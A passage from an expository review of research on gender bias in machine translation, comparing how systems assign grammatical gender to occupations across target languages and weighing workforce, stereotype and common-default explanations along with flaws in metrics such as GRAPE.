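| Hindi | 51% | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Urdu | 44% | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Croatian and Serbian are the most useful comparison. Their speakers understand each other easily, and their rules for gender are practically the same. Yet the model was wrong 14 percentage points more often in Serbian, a difference that the amount of gender marking can't explain.

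More errors also don't always mean more bias against women. Serbian was the only language in which this model gave women the correct gender more than half the time. The test has equal numbers of men and women, and overall accuracy in Serbian was 52 per cent, so the errors must have affected men nearly as often as women. The difference could be real, but a program that often misread Serbian nouns would produce the same result.

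In all 20 languages, this model's accuracy fell more for women than for men when the person's job didn't match the stereotype for their gender. In German, it fell by 31 points for women in jobs associated with men and by 13 points for men in jobs associated with women. Both drops were close to zero in Hindi and Urdu, where the model seldom used feminine nouns for women in any job.

Renduchintala and Williams also invented occupations, including "nurson", "farper" and "plumbervist", which have no stereotypes of their own, although they resemble real words and so may carry some associations. The model still did better with "he" or "father" than with "she" or "mother". This suggests a general masculine default on top of the stereotypes about particular jobs.

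### Out of and into genderless languages

A target language with little gender marking can still show a strong bias. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) used Google Translate to turn gender-neutral sentences from twelve languages into English, such as the Finnish *hän on* ("he or she is") plus an occupation. They tested 1,019 occupations. The target language was always English, so its grammar didn't vary.

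| Source language | "He" | "She" | Neutral pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Estonian | 72.2% | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% |
| Finnish | 56.6% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% |

(The remaining translations had no pronoun that the researchers could identify.)

Basque stands out partly because its test sentences had no pronoun, only the equivalent of "is an engineer", so Google Translate often produced something other than "he" or "she". But Finnish and Estonian are close relatives, and the test sentences in both had a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she". Finnish sentences still produced "she" twice as often as Estonian ones. A single gendered word in the target language was enough to show a large imbalance. Averaged over all twelve languages, 59 per cent of the translations had "he" and 12 per cent had "she", although women held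 about 41 per cent of these jobs in the United States.

Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, found even fewer women in translations from Turkish to English. Across 1,617 occupations, Google Translate used "she" in 1.1 per cent of sentences and SYSTRAN in 5.1 per cent. Their more surprising result came from translating English into Turkish. Turkish grammar never requires a speaker to mark gender, so these translations should show no bias if grammar alone creates it.

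The Turkish word *kardeş* means "sibling", and a speaker can add a word to specify a brother (*erkek kardeş*) or a sister (*kız kardeş*). Google Translate turned "My sister is a soccer player" into a sentence about a "female sibling", but "My brother is a soccer player" into one about a "sibling". Both translations are correct, and only comparing them shows that the system treated male soccer players as the default.

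Ciora and colleagues tested this with four pairs of English words, including "brother" and "sister". On average, four commercial systems left the gender unmarked for 47.7 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. The figure for women came entirely from *yeğen* ("niece" or "nephew"), which the systems never marked for anyone. Without that word, they marked every woman's gender but left about 30 per cent of men unmarked. They were also more likely to leave a man unmarked if his job or activity was stereotypically male.

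The strength of the effect varies among genderless languages. Murillo and colleagues found a weaker and less systematic gender effect in translations into Basque. Translations from Spanish tended to be better when the text was about men, while translations from English were not consistently better for either gender.

### Newer translation models

Most of these tests used systems from 2022 or earlier, and some newer models are better at using a stated gender. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues published results for translation-tuned models based on Llama2 and Gemma2. The table shows how often each model got both the "he" and the "she" version right across 1,582 pairs of WinoMT sentences.

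| Model | Italian | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 43.6% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 72.2% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 87.0% |

Italian was the hardest language for all three models, and also for the two base models before translation training. It was the hardest in the Geneva experiment too. But Spanish marks gender on articles, nouns and adjectives much as Italian does, and TowerPlus did 23 points better in Spanish than in Italian.

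TowerPlus also shows that a strong masculine default doesn't have to mean many errors. It used masculine forms for English "they" more often in Spanish than in the other three languages, but it was also most accurate in Spanish when the English had "he" or "she". Whether Spanish ranks as the best or worst of the four therefore depends on which of these is measured.

Manna and colleagues investigated how the models override the default. A model's attention is split between hundreds of components called heads. The researchers found the heads that gave the most weight to "he" or "she" as the model produced the occupation, and switched them off. Switching off four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 heads turned 74 per cent of the correct feminine choices in Italian masculine, but only 9.5 per cent of the correct masculine choices feminine. Switching off random heads had little effect.

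French and Spanish showed the same imbalance, and many of the attention heads that responded most to the pronoun were the same across languages. TowerPlus was more robust: 27 per cent of its feminine choices changed in Italian and 19 per cent in Spanish, compared with 0.6 per cent of masculine ones in both. So the models seem to rely on the pronoun mainly to produce a feminine form, and to use the masculine without it. This supports the view that languages share a masculine default, and that models differ in how reliably they correct it. The study did not include languages with very different gender systems.

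These models have 7 or 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is small by current standards. Larger systems can still make the same kind of error. On 26 July 2026, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante* whether the sentence used "he" or "she". The test's masculine form is *il governante*, but that usually means a ruler. A good translator would probably look for another word, but the test allows only the two noun forms.

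### How programs misread gender

Like the choice of "correct" noun, the way a test detects gender can create differences between languages. Most of these experiments use a program to identify the gender of each translated noun. In the standard WinoMT procedure, a noun whose gender the program can't determine counts as an error, even if the translation is correct.

This may explain some of the very low scores from 2019. If a system made everyone masculine and the program read every noun correctly, accuracy would be about 47 per cent, the share of sentences about men. Google Translate scored below 40 per cent in Italian, Russian and Ukrainian. The program probably often found no clear gender in these languages, since Google Translate is unlikely to have done worse than a system that made everyone masculine.

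Some words cause particular problems:

- French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, which hides whether it is masculine or feminine. With an epicene noun, as in French *l'artiste* ("the artist"), nothing in the noun phrase shows the gender.
- Hebrew normally leaves out vowel marks, and without them the words for a male and a female baker look identical.
- Stanovsky and colleagues give Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") and French *soldat* ("soldier") as examples of nouns with no feminine form, so a system can't produce the form that the test expects for a woman.
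- In Russian, sometimes only the verb shows that a person is a woman, so a program that reads only the noun will count her as a man.

Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check 100 translations for each system and language. The program's labels matched theirs 87 per cent of the time on average and at least 85 per cent in every case, while the native speakers agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to show a large bias within one language, but not to rank Hebrew above Spanish on a difference of 0.6 points.

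Separating errors from unclear results changes how the languages compare. M2M100 seems ten points better in German than in Spanish when measured by the share of correct translations, but it is slightly better in Spanish when only translations with a clear gender are counted. The gap between Hindi and Urdu also shrinks from seven points to about two.

Renduchintala and Williams attribute most unclear results to mistranslations, such as Spanish *ingeniería* ("engineering") for "engineer". But between 17 and 22 per cent of results were unclear in Spanish for all four models tested, compared with only 2 or 3 per cent in Portuguese for every model that covered it. Such a stable difference between two closely related languages suggests that the programs used to analyse the nouns, or the nouns themselves, also contributed.

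### Is it just poor translation?

A system with little training text in a language may make more gender errors there, along with more errors of other kinds. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured both gender errors and general translation quality for OPUS-MT and M2M100. They scored general quality on a separate set of texts using COMET, a program that estimates how good a translation is. Higher scores are better, although they aren't exactly comparable between languages.

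| Target language | OPUS-MT quality | OPUS-MT gender accuracy | M2M100 quality | M2M100 gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.9 | 68.0% | 72.1 | 70.8% |
| French | 83.6 | 64.3% | 73.1 | 61.7% |
| Russian | 79.4 | 48.6% | 58.6 | 48.5% |
| Ukrainian | 70.8 | 45.3% | 52.9 | 47.8% |

Languages that are translated better tend to have better gender accuracy, but the connection mostly disappears when systems are compared within one language. M2M100's general quality in Spanish was almost 13 points lower than OPUS-MT's, but it got gender right slightly more often. In Russian, its quality was 21 points lower and its gender accuracy was practically the same. OPUS-MT translated Russian nearly as well as French by this measure, but its gender accuracy was much lower in Russian, perhaps partly because Russian uses masculine nouns for women.

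General quality is therefore a poor guide to gender errors, because a good average can hide them. For this reason, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has a separate programme of specialised tests. According to WMT (2026), a fluent translation may be seriously misleading even when everything around it is nearly perfect.

### Quality scores that favour one gender

The programs that score translation quality can also have a gender bias. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a system, so if masculine translations score higher, developers may select systems that produce more of them.

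*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten programs that score translations. Its source texts leave a person's gender open, unlike those in WinoMT and a later test, MT-GenEval, which contain clues to it. The sources are in English, Finnish and Turkish and the translations are in 11 grammatical gender languages, making 33 language pairs with 8,771 texts each. Every text has a masculine and a feminine translation that should otherwise be identical. Since both are acceptable, a fair program should give them the same score.

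None of the ten did. The differences were statistically significant in every language and mostly favoured the masculine. For each occupation, the researchers averaged the difference over all programs and languages and expressed it as a percentage of the range of scores. The largest average difference was 18.0 per cent in favour of the masculine and 7.2 per cent in favour of the feminine. Masculine translations scored higher for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and feminine ones scored higher for jobs such as childcare worker and midwife.

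The size of the difference also varied with the target language. With Finnish sources, it averaged 16.8 per cent in Arabic, 16.6 per cent in Icelandic and 16.4 per cent in Russian, but only 10.9 per cent in Greek and 9.0 per cent in French. These are averages of the absolute difference, regardless of which gender scored higher. English sources seem to produce larger differences in several languages, but their averages include UvA-MT, which was by far the most sensitive to gender and scored only translations from English. UvA-MT's average difference was larger than its reported range of scores, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

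Some of the variation may come from how the researchers made the translations. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote both versions, and a newer Claude model checked a tenth of them. It classified 98 per cent of the Portuguese pairs but 87 per cent of the Icelandic pairs as differing only in gender, though a manual check found that most of the rejected pairs were acceptable. The published Icelandic example also marks a professor's gender by adding *Herra* ("Mr") or *Frú* ("Mrs"), a word choice that the grammar does not require.

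Filandrianos and colleagues then compared each text's score difference with its gender density, the share of words that differ between the masculine and feminine versions. The correlation was positive for all ten programs, at 0.47 for UvA-MT and between 0.02 and 0.22 for the others. More gender marking therefore went with more bias in these scores, but only weakly for most programs. The researchers think the programs add a small preference or penalty for each gendered word, so a translation with a masculine article, noun and adjective may gain more than one with only a masculine noun.

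## Do translations follow the country or a common pattern?

The amount of gender marking explains little of the difference between target languages, which leaves the country and the training data as competing explanations. If translations follow the country, the gender given to an English occupation should vary between target languages according to who does the job where people speak each language, or who they believe does it. If a system applies the same pattern to every language, the occupation should keep its gender, and two systems' Greek translations should differ more from each other than one system's Greek translations differ from its French ones.

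Occupations whose workforce or reputation differs between countries can help show whether translations follow the country or a common pattern. Most occupations don't help, because both explanations predict the same translation. For example, plumbers are mostly men and nurses mostly women all over Europe, so both explanations predict a masculine plumber and a feminine nurse in Greek and in French.

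### A score for comparing translations with a workforce

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues introduced a measure called GRAPE (Gender Ratio Probabilities), which compares a system's output with a reference distribution. For either gender,

GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r*

where *p* is that gender's share of the system's gendered translations and *r* is its share in the reference. A score of 0 means that the two shares match, 1 means that the form appears twice as often as the reference would predict, and −1 means that it never appears. Neutral translations don't count.

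The system in the earlier example makes 80 per cent of its plumbers men. Compared with an even split, its masculine score is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Compared with a workforce in which 95 per cent of plumbers are men, it is (0.8 − 0.95) / 0.95, or about −0.16. When the reference is an even split, the formula *p* = (1 + GRAPE) / 2 converts a masculine score back into a share.

### The same texts in Greek and French

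The researchers used the measure on GAMBIT, a collection of 9,805 English texts about 436 occupations, which cover an entire international classification of jobs. The texts are short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations, and they contain no clues to the person's gender. The researchers had hoped to use real texts, but more than 250,000 random ones covered only 43 of the occupations, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the collection. Specialists in gender studies and social policy then removed unsuitable texts.

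Six systems then translated the texts into Greek and French. Two of them are versions of NLLB, Meta's open translation system for 200 languages. Claude also labelled the gender of the occupations in the translations. In a separate trial, its labels were 98 per cent accurate in French and over 99 per cent accurate in Greek. The table shows the published scores converted into masculine shares. The last column shows how closely each system's gender choices for each occupation in French matched its choices in Greek.

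| System | Masculine in French | Masculine in Greek | French–Greek correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 96% | 95.5% | 0.86 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 83% | 79% | 0.48 |
| M2M100 | 97% | 97.5% | 0.85 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 93% | 89% | 0.75 |
| Google Translate | 96% | 98.5% | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 | 93.5% | 96% | 0.89 |

Labour statistics allow a crude first test. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used workforce data for France and Greece from an EU survey covering 2011 to 2023. Their scores imply that men make up about 51 per cent of the reference workforce in France and 57 per cent in Greece. If translations followed the country, every system should have used more masculine forms in Greek than in French. Three of the six systems did, and the average share of masculine forms was 93 per cent in both languages. This is only weak evidence against the idea that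 translations follow the country, because a six-point difference between workforces might not show up in systems already so close to 100 per cent.

On average, the systems used the same gender in more than 80 per cent of translations for 374 of the 436 occupations, and never varied the gender for 293. Decoding that always picks the most likely form would produce this lack of variation. The few occupations they made mostly feminine, including nurses, midwives and supervisors of cleaners, were largely the same in both languages and across all systems. The systems made nearly all the others masculine, including visual artists and secondary school teachers, whom people don't particularly associate with men.

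The clearest mismatch between translations and a local workforce is for French secretaries. Most systems used masculine forms in over 80 per cent of the French texts about "administrative and specialised secretaries", although more than 90 per cent of people in these jobs in France in 2023 were women. A shortage of feminine nouns probably doesn't explain this, because *secrétaire* has the same form for men and women. A system that uses it only has to write *la* instead of *le* for a woman.

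### One system, two languages

The French–Greek correlations average 0.757. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues suggest that the systems may use a shared internal representation that carries the same preferences into both languages, or that French and Greek speakers may have similar biases. The workforces of the two countries could also be similar, but the published results don't include a correlation between them. The 0.757 average alone therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

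That figure is more informative when compared with the published correlations between different systems within one language, which average 0.58 in French and 0.52 in Greek. A system's Greek translations resemble its own French translations more than they resemble other systems' Greek. Claude's Greek, for example, has a correlation of 0.89 with its French but only 0.54 with Google Translate's Greek. If each system had learned its Greek patterns from Greek texts, the systems' Greek translations should agree with each other more than they do.

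This is the study's best evidence for a common pattern, but it has problems. The systems range from small open models to a large commercial one, so some of their disagreement comes from differences in quality. Most occupations are translated as masculine nearly every time, so the correlations depend on a fairly small number of others. The larger NLLB model also behaves differently from the rest. The correlation between its French and Greek translations is only 0.48, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues suggest that it may treat gender in a more language-specific way. But it also matched the other systems poorly in both languages, so it may just be less consistent.

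The results of Manna and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the English used "they", each of their three translation-tuned models had a masculine share that varied by 4 to 9 percentage points across the four target languages, while the models differed from one another by 13 to 20 points within a single language.

### Ratings from 1975

A system's translations could reflect what people believe about jobs rather than who does them. To test this, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used Eva Shinar's 1975 ratings of 129 occupations, which range from 1 (most masculine) to 7 (most feminine). They matched the ratings to 59 groups of jobs, then correlated each system's feminine share separately with the ratings and with women's share of the national workforce.

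| Target language | Average correlation with the 1975 ratings | Average correlation with the national workforce |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Greek | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that the systems match stereotypes slightly but consistently better than they match real employment, and that their output often resembles the labour market of decades ago. The average difference is only about 0.06, and the larger NLLB model showed none in French. With only 59 groups of jobs, a difference of this size in any one system could easily be due to chance.

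The paper doesn't report who Shinar's raters were, so it's unclear whose stereotypes the ratings reflect. Beggs and Doolittle (1993), in *Perceptions now and then of occupational sex typing*, had 142 college students rate the same 129 occupations and again found a range from masculine to feminine, so the ratings weren't peculiar to one group in one year. But the paper uses Shinar's single list of English job titles to represent stereotypes in both France and Greece, so it can't detect a belief that Greeks hold and the French don't.

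Shinar's 1975 ratings, which include no Greek data, predicted the Greek translations slightly better than the Greek workforce did. This is some evidence against the idea that translations follow local workforces. Local beliefs could still be involved, because beliefs in Greece today may resemble Shinar's ratings. Testing this would require recent Greek ratings, to see whether they predict the translations better than Shinar's do.

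Even good local ratings of gender stereotypes would largely match the actual share of women in each occupation. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared English speakers' estimates of the share of women in 422 occupations with official sources, most of them British. They found real figures for 290 of the occupations and considered 205 of these unproblematic. The estimates were close to the real figures on average, and the correlation was high, with some notable exceptions. Researchers have to rely on those exceptions to test whether a system follows people's beliefs about occupations or the actual gender ratios.

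### From Basque into Spanish and French

Murillo and colleagues compared translations with a smaller and more local workforce. They had GPT-4o translate the WinoMT sentences from English into Basque, then corrected the translations by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Pairs of English sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" became identical in Basque, so they removed the duplicates, leaving 1,827 sentences with 78 occupations.

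Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and fourteen of those systems also translated them into French. The researchers correlated the share of feminine translations for each occupation with the share of women working in that occupation in the Basque Country, using July 2025 figures from the region's public employment service. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
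|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 70B | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.191 | 0.166 |

GPT-5's correlation in Spanish means that the workforce accounts for about a quarter of the variation between occupations, compared with less than 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Over the 14 systems tested in both languages, the average correlation was 0.30 in Spanish and 0.29 in French, and the differences between systems were far larger. Murillo and colleagues say that correlations are generally lower in French and suggest that grammar or training data may be the reason, but a gap of 0.01 hardly needs explaining.

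Latxa is Llama with further training for Basque, which raised the correlation in Spanish from 0.215 to 0.409. The model may have learned something from Basque texts about who does which job in the Basque Country. It may also understand Basque job titles better, which would raise the correlation because a model that mistakes one occupation for another will match any workforce poorly.

None of these correlations shows that a system follows the Basque Country in particular. Suppose a system's translations reflect the American workforce, with a correlation of 0.5, and the American and Basque workforces correlate at 0.9. The translations would then correlate at about 0.45 with the Basque workforce, even with no other connection between them. To show that a system follows one country, a study has to show that another country's figures fit worse.

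Correlation also doesn't measure how often a system uses feminine forms overall. A system that used them at one-tenth of women's share of every job would still have a correlation of 1. If women were 90 per cent of receptionists and 50 per cent of cooks, for example, it would use feminine forms for only 9 per cent of receptionists and 5 per cent of cooks. This is why Murillo and colleagues also calculated GRAPE scores.

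### A trap in the scores

The masculine GRAPE scores in the Basque study are very large for some occupations. Housekeepers have the highest, at 23.4 in Spanish when averaged over the systems, compared with 7.7 for receptionists. However, the masculine shares behind these scores do not show that the systems are three times as biased about housekeepers.

Men are only 3.5 per cent of housekeepers in the Basque figures. Their score of 23.4 means that masculine forms appeared 24.4 times as often as that, or in about 85 per cent of translations. Men are 10.7 per cent of receptionists, and masculine forms appeared 8.7 times as often as that, or in about 93 per cent of translations. So the systems made receptionists masculine more often than housekeepers.

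| Occupation | Women in the Basque workforce | Masculine score in Spanish | Highest possible score | Masculine translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

The problem is the division by *r*. The highest possible score is (1 − *r*) / *r*, which grows quickly as *r* approaches zero. An occupation with almost no men can therefore get a very large masculine score, while one that is half male cannot score above 1. The scores are correct as ratios, but they rank occupations mainly by how few men do them.

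The same problem arises in the other direction for nurses, whom several systems consistently made feminine. Their feminine score was 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French, which Murillo and colleagues describe as very weak overrepresentation of women. But a mostly female occupation can only produce a small score. If women were, say, 80 per cent of the nurses in the reference, the feminine score could not exceed 0.25, even if every nurse were translated as a woman.

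Rare job titles can also produce high scores by accident. The highest feminine score in Spanish was 3.09, for *ertzain*, a Basque police officer. One system often translated the word as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is a feminine noun.

The same source sentences produced similar shares of masculine translations in French and Spanish. The French shares were about 90 per cent for housekeepers and 95 per cent for receptionists. But Spanish and French are closely related, and the study didn't compare the translations with the workforces of Spain and France, so the similarity is consistent with translations following either the country or a common pattern.

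### Translating into Basque

Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, translating into Basque, which doesn't require a system to choose a gender. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from a standard translation test, made a masculine and a feminine version of each, and wrote matching Basque reference translations. A system that handles men and women equally well should translate both versions into Basque equally well.

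When translating from Spanish, every system scored the masculine and feminine versions within half a point of each other on a 0-to-100 scale that measures overlap with the reference translation. Only Batua, a service built in the Basque Country, did significantly better with the masculine on both quality measures. When translating from English, two systems did significantly better with the feminine, and one of them, NLLB, did so by 1.5 points.

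Some of the advantage for Spanish masculine sentences came from the generic masculine, which appeared in 60 per cent of them. For example, one sentence is about *los parisinos*, meaning Parisians in general. The feminine version, *las parisinas*, refers only to Parisian women, a less common subject. Three systems translated the masculine versions of such sentences significantly better on at least one measure. The difference may reflect the unusual content of the feminine versions more than their gender, so these results add little to the case for either explanation.

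### Whose workforce should count?

A system translating an Estonian newspaper report about a doctor into Greek may have to choose the doctor's gender, because Greek shows it and Estonian doesn't. Nearly three-quarters of doctors in Estonia are women, while men are a slight majority in Greece. The report is probably about someone in Estonia, so the best guess is that the doctor is a woman. But a system that has learned from Greek texts will follow what Greek writers say about doctors, and most of the doctors they write about work in Greece.

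The source country's workforce therefore shows how often a guess about gender is likely to be right. The target country's workforce is more relevant to the cultural explanation, because that explanation concerns the texts from which the system learned to write the target language.

Murillo and colleagues use workforce data from the source country, which makes sense for a Basque text about people in the Basque Country. Their correlations therefore do not directly test whether Spanish output follows Spain's workforce or French output follows France's.

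Only one of these studies, *How to measure gender bias in machine translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2022), used statistics from both the source-language and the target-language country. It had Google Translate put Hungarian sentences about occupations into English in April 2020. Hungarian, like Estonian, has one pronoun for "he" and "she". The study found that 35 per cent of the English pronouns were wrong when judged by the Hungarian census and 44 per cent when judged by American statistics. The translations were the same in both cases, so the nine-point difference came from the choice of country.

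Farkas and Németh also used a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians said whether they saw jobs as masculine or feminine. Judged against the survey, 20 per cent of the pronouns were wrong, fewer than when judged against either country's workforce statistics. This agrees with the GAMBIT result that translations match beliefs better than workforces. This time the raters came from Hungary, but Hungarian was the source language and the output was in English. A system with common European stereotypes would probably match Hungarian beliefs fairly well without having learned anything specific to Hungary.

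A target language is also hard to match to a single country, because people in several countries may speak it. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge that people speak French and Greek outside France and Greece, which they use only as examples. Using France alone leaves out Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and many African countries, whose French texts a translation system may also learn from. The same problem arises in psychology. Burnel, Esnard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* that the French ratings in the study by Misersky and colleagues came from Switzerland, where stereotypes may differ from those in France.

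### Tests with one country's stereotypes

Many tests apply one country's labels to every language, so they don't address this question. WinoMT and GENDEROUS, for example, use American labels. Feng and colleagues also used one list of 18 occupations for English, French and Chinese, though they did not study translation.

Using American stereotype labels can hide the differences that the cultural explanation predicts, because it can make the languages whose speakers' stereotypes differ most from American ones look the least biased. Suppose a system gets a person's gender right 90 per cent of the time when it fits the local stereotype and 50 per cent of the time when it contradicts it, a gap of 40 points. If the local stereotype is the reverse of the American one for two occupations in ten, the system would score 82 per cent on sentences labelled "pro-stereotypical" and 58 per cent on those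 labelled "anti-stereotypical", a gap of only 24 points.

The damage is probably modest within Europe, but it could be serious for a language such as Hindi, because Kazemi and colleagues found that Indians and Americans see secretaries quite differently.

*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) replaced the American labels with German ones. Its test, WinoMTDE, has 288 German sentences adapted from WinoMT, half about women and half about men. An occupation counts as male if men make up more than half of its category in German labour statistics. *Managerin*, a woman manager, is anti-stereotypical because 77 per cent of German managing directors and board members are men.

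Six systems translated the German sentences into seven languages. The article and noun mark each person's gender in German, so the test measures errors rather than how a system chooses a gender when the source doesn't specify one. Google Translate still translated the feminine *die Managerin* into Spanish as the masculine *el gerente*. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate system in all seven languages, with accuracy ranging from 95.8 per cent in Spanish to 55.4 per cent in Russian. The real figures are probably somewhat higher, since the test counted nouns of unclear gender as errors.

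The table compares Google Translate's stereotype gaps in Kappl's test with those Stanovsky and colleagues found in 2019 using English sentences and American labels. Kappl calculated the gap from accuracy and notes that the 2019 study's code did the same, although its paper describes the measure as F1.

| Target language | English source, American labels (2019) | German source, German labels (2025) |
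|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 37.8 | 17.5 |
| French | 26.7 | 16.2 |
| Italian | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| Spanish | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Arabic | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Russian | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Ukrainian | 10.8 | 11.6 |

The gaps are mostly smaller, as expected when the source marks gender more often, though six years of changes to Google Translate may also have reduced them. The languages rank in nearly the same order, so the change from American to German labels didn't remove whatever makes the gap large in Hebrew and small in Russian.

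National stereotypes may still matter despite this result. Kappl's labels are German for every target language, so Russian translations still aren't compared with Russian beliefs. One person assigned the labels, using broad categories. Changing the labels only matters for occupations where the majority gender differs between the two countries, and there may be few of these. The stereotype gap also varied greatly between systems translating into the same language. In French, Amazon Translate was 24.5 points more accurate when the person's gender fitted the German stereotype, while DeepL was 2.3 points less accurate.

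### Cooks in France and Brazil

There is still no test built around occupations that are associated with men in one country and women in another, but ratings that would make one possible now exist. In 2024, Burnel and colleagues asked 116 people in France and 110 in Brazil to rate how masculine or feminine 56 occupations seemed, from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). They chose occupations with separate masculine and feminine nouns in both French and Brazilian Portuguese.

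Participants from the two countries mostly agreed on occupational gender stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.88. Both groups saw 34 of the occupations as masculine and 13 as feminine. They differed on the other nine, with clearly opposite stereotypes for two of them.

| Occupation | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 35.0 | 63.5 |
| Pastry chef | 40.8 | 71.8 |
| Doctor | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| Nurse | 72.9 | 69.9 |

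If translations follow local beliefs, the pastry chef in "The pastry chef finished the work" should be translated as a woman more often in Brazilian Portuguese (*a confeiteira*) than in French (*la pâtissière*), while doctors and nurses should be gendered about the same way in both. If translations follow a common pattern, the pastry chef should have the same gender in both languages. Cooks are a less clear test because *cuisinière*, the French word for a woman cook, also means a kitchen stove, and a system may use it less often for that reason.

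Two occupations are too few to settle the question, and the Brazilian participants were on average 13 years younger than the French ones and came from universities. Portugal would be a useful third country to study because European and Brazilian Portuguese share most of their grammar, and some translation services offer them as separate target languages. If people in Portugal saw pastry chefs as the French do, a difference between translations into the two varieties could hardly be due to grammar.

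The GAMBIT data would also allow a much larger test. For each occupation, one could subtract the share of workers who are men in Greece from the share in France, then subtract the share of Greek translations that are masculine from the French share. If translations follow the country, the two differences should be correlated across occupations. None of the studies here reports such a comparison for any pair of languages with the system and source text held constant.

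Finished translations might not be sensitive enough to show whether gender choices follow the country or a common pattern, because smaller differences between countries don't show up when a system always picks the most likely form. Measuring the probability of the masculine and feminine forms directly would avoid this problem.

Extending the test to many more languages would raise the problem of grammar again. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises the Icelandic part of GAMBIT+, the later collection of paired masculine and feminine translations, because many pairs use feminine job titles that are wrong or invented by the model. Icelandic has few real pairs. Of 394 occupation terms that Friðriksdóttir and Einarsson examined, 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter, so a count of nouns in Icelandic would be about 97 per cent masculine regardless of who did the jobs.

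## What should the translation say when the source is silent?

A translation is biased only relative to some standard for what the system should have written, and comparisons between target languages often run into disagreements between standards. For example, an Icelandic translation in which 97 per cent of the job titles are masculine looks badly biased compared with an even split, but it may contain no mistakes under the traditional rules of Icelandic.

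When the English does not indicate a person's gender, a translation system has five main options. It could use the masculine for everyone, as traditional grammars prescribe. It could use masculine and feminine forms equally often, or in the proportions of men and women in the local workforce. It could also use wording that leaves gender open, or give both forms.

### Five verdicts on the same output

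French secretaries are mostly women, but most systems in the GAMBIT test made them masculine. Suppose women are 90 per cent of secretaries, and two systems each translate 100 sentences about secretaries. System A makes 80 masculine and 20 feminine, while system B makes 10 masculine and 90 feminine. The table shows how many of each system's translations would have to change to meet each standard.

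| Standard | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | 20 | 90 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 40 |
| Same shares as the workforce | 70 | 0 |
| Neutral wording | 100 | 100 |
| Both forms | 100 | 100 |

System B is perfect if the standard is the workforce, but nearly always wrong if the standard is the generic masculine. Even the size of system A's bias depends on the standard, since its masculine GRAPE score is 0.6 against equal shares and 7 against the workforce.

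### How readers understand the generic masculine

The generic masculine has several advantages. Children learn it at school, it doesn't require guessing who does which job, and a system that followed it consistently would treat nurses and plumbers alike. Many people also write this way. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave six language models thousands of everyday French instructions and looked for masculine nouns in the answers. They filtered out texts about particular men, so the remaining masculine nouns were mostly generic.

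When the instruction contained no generic masculine, 27.57 per cent of the answers used it. That figure is low mainly because many answers mentioned no people. Among the answers that mentioned people, between 69 and 76 per cent used the generic masculine, and French texts written by people were in the same range. Inclusive forms such as *vendeur(euse)* ("salesman or saleswoman") appeared less than once per 100 nouns for people in every model's answers, while neutral nouns such as *personne* appeared 15 to 18 times per 100.

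The models' answers also tended to match the user's style. When the instruction contained a generic masculine, so did 78.55 per cent of the answers, and neutral nouns fell to between 5 and 9 per 100. Doyen and Todirascu tested fairly small, older models on question answering, not translation. Still, a French translation full of generic masculines would not stand out from what French people write.

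The objection is that readers don't understand the masculine as the rule intends. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, tested this in English, French and German. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as social workers walking through a station, then judged whether a second sentence mentioning some of the women or some of the men in the group was a sensible continuation. In French and German, the noun for the group was masculine plural. If readers take that form as generic, they should accept continuations about women as readily as those about men.

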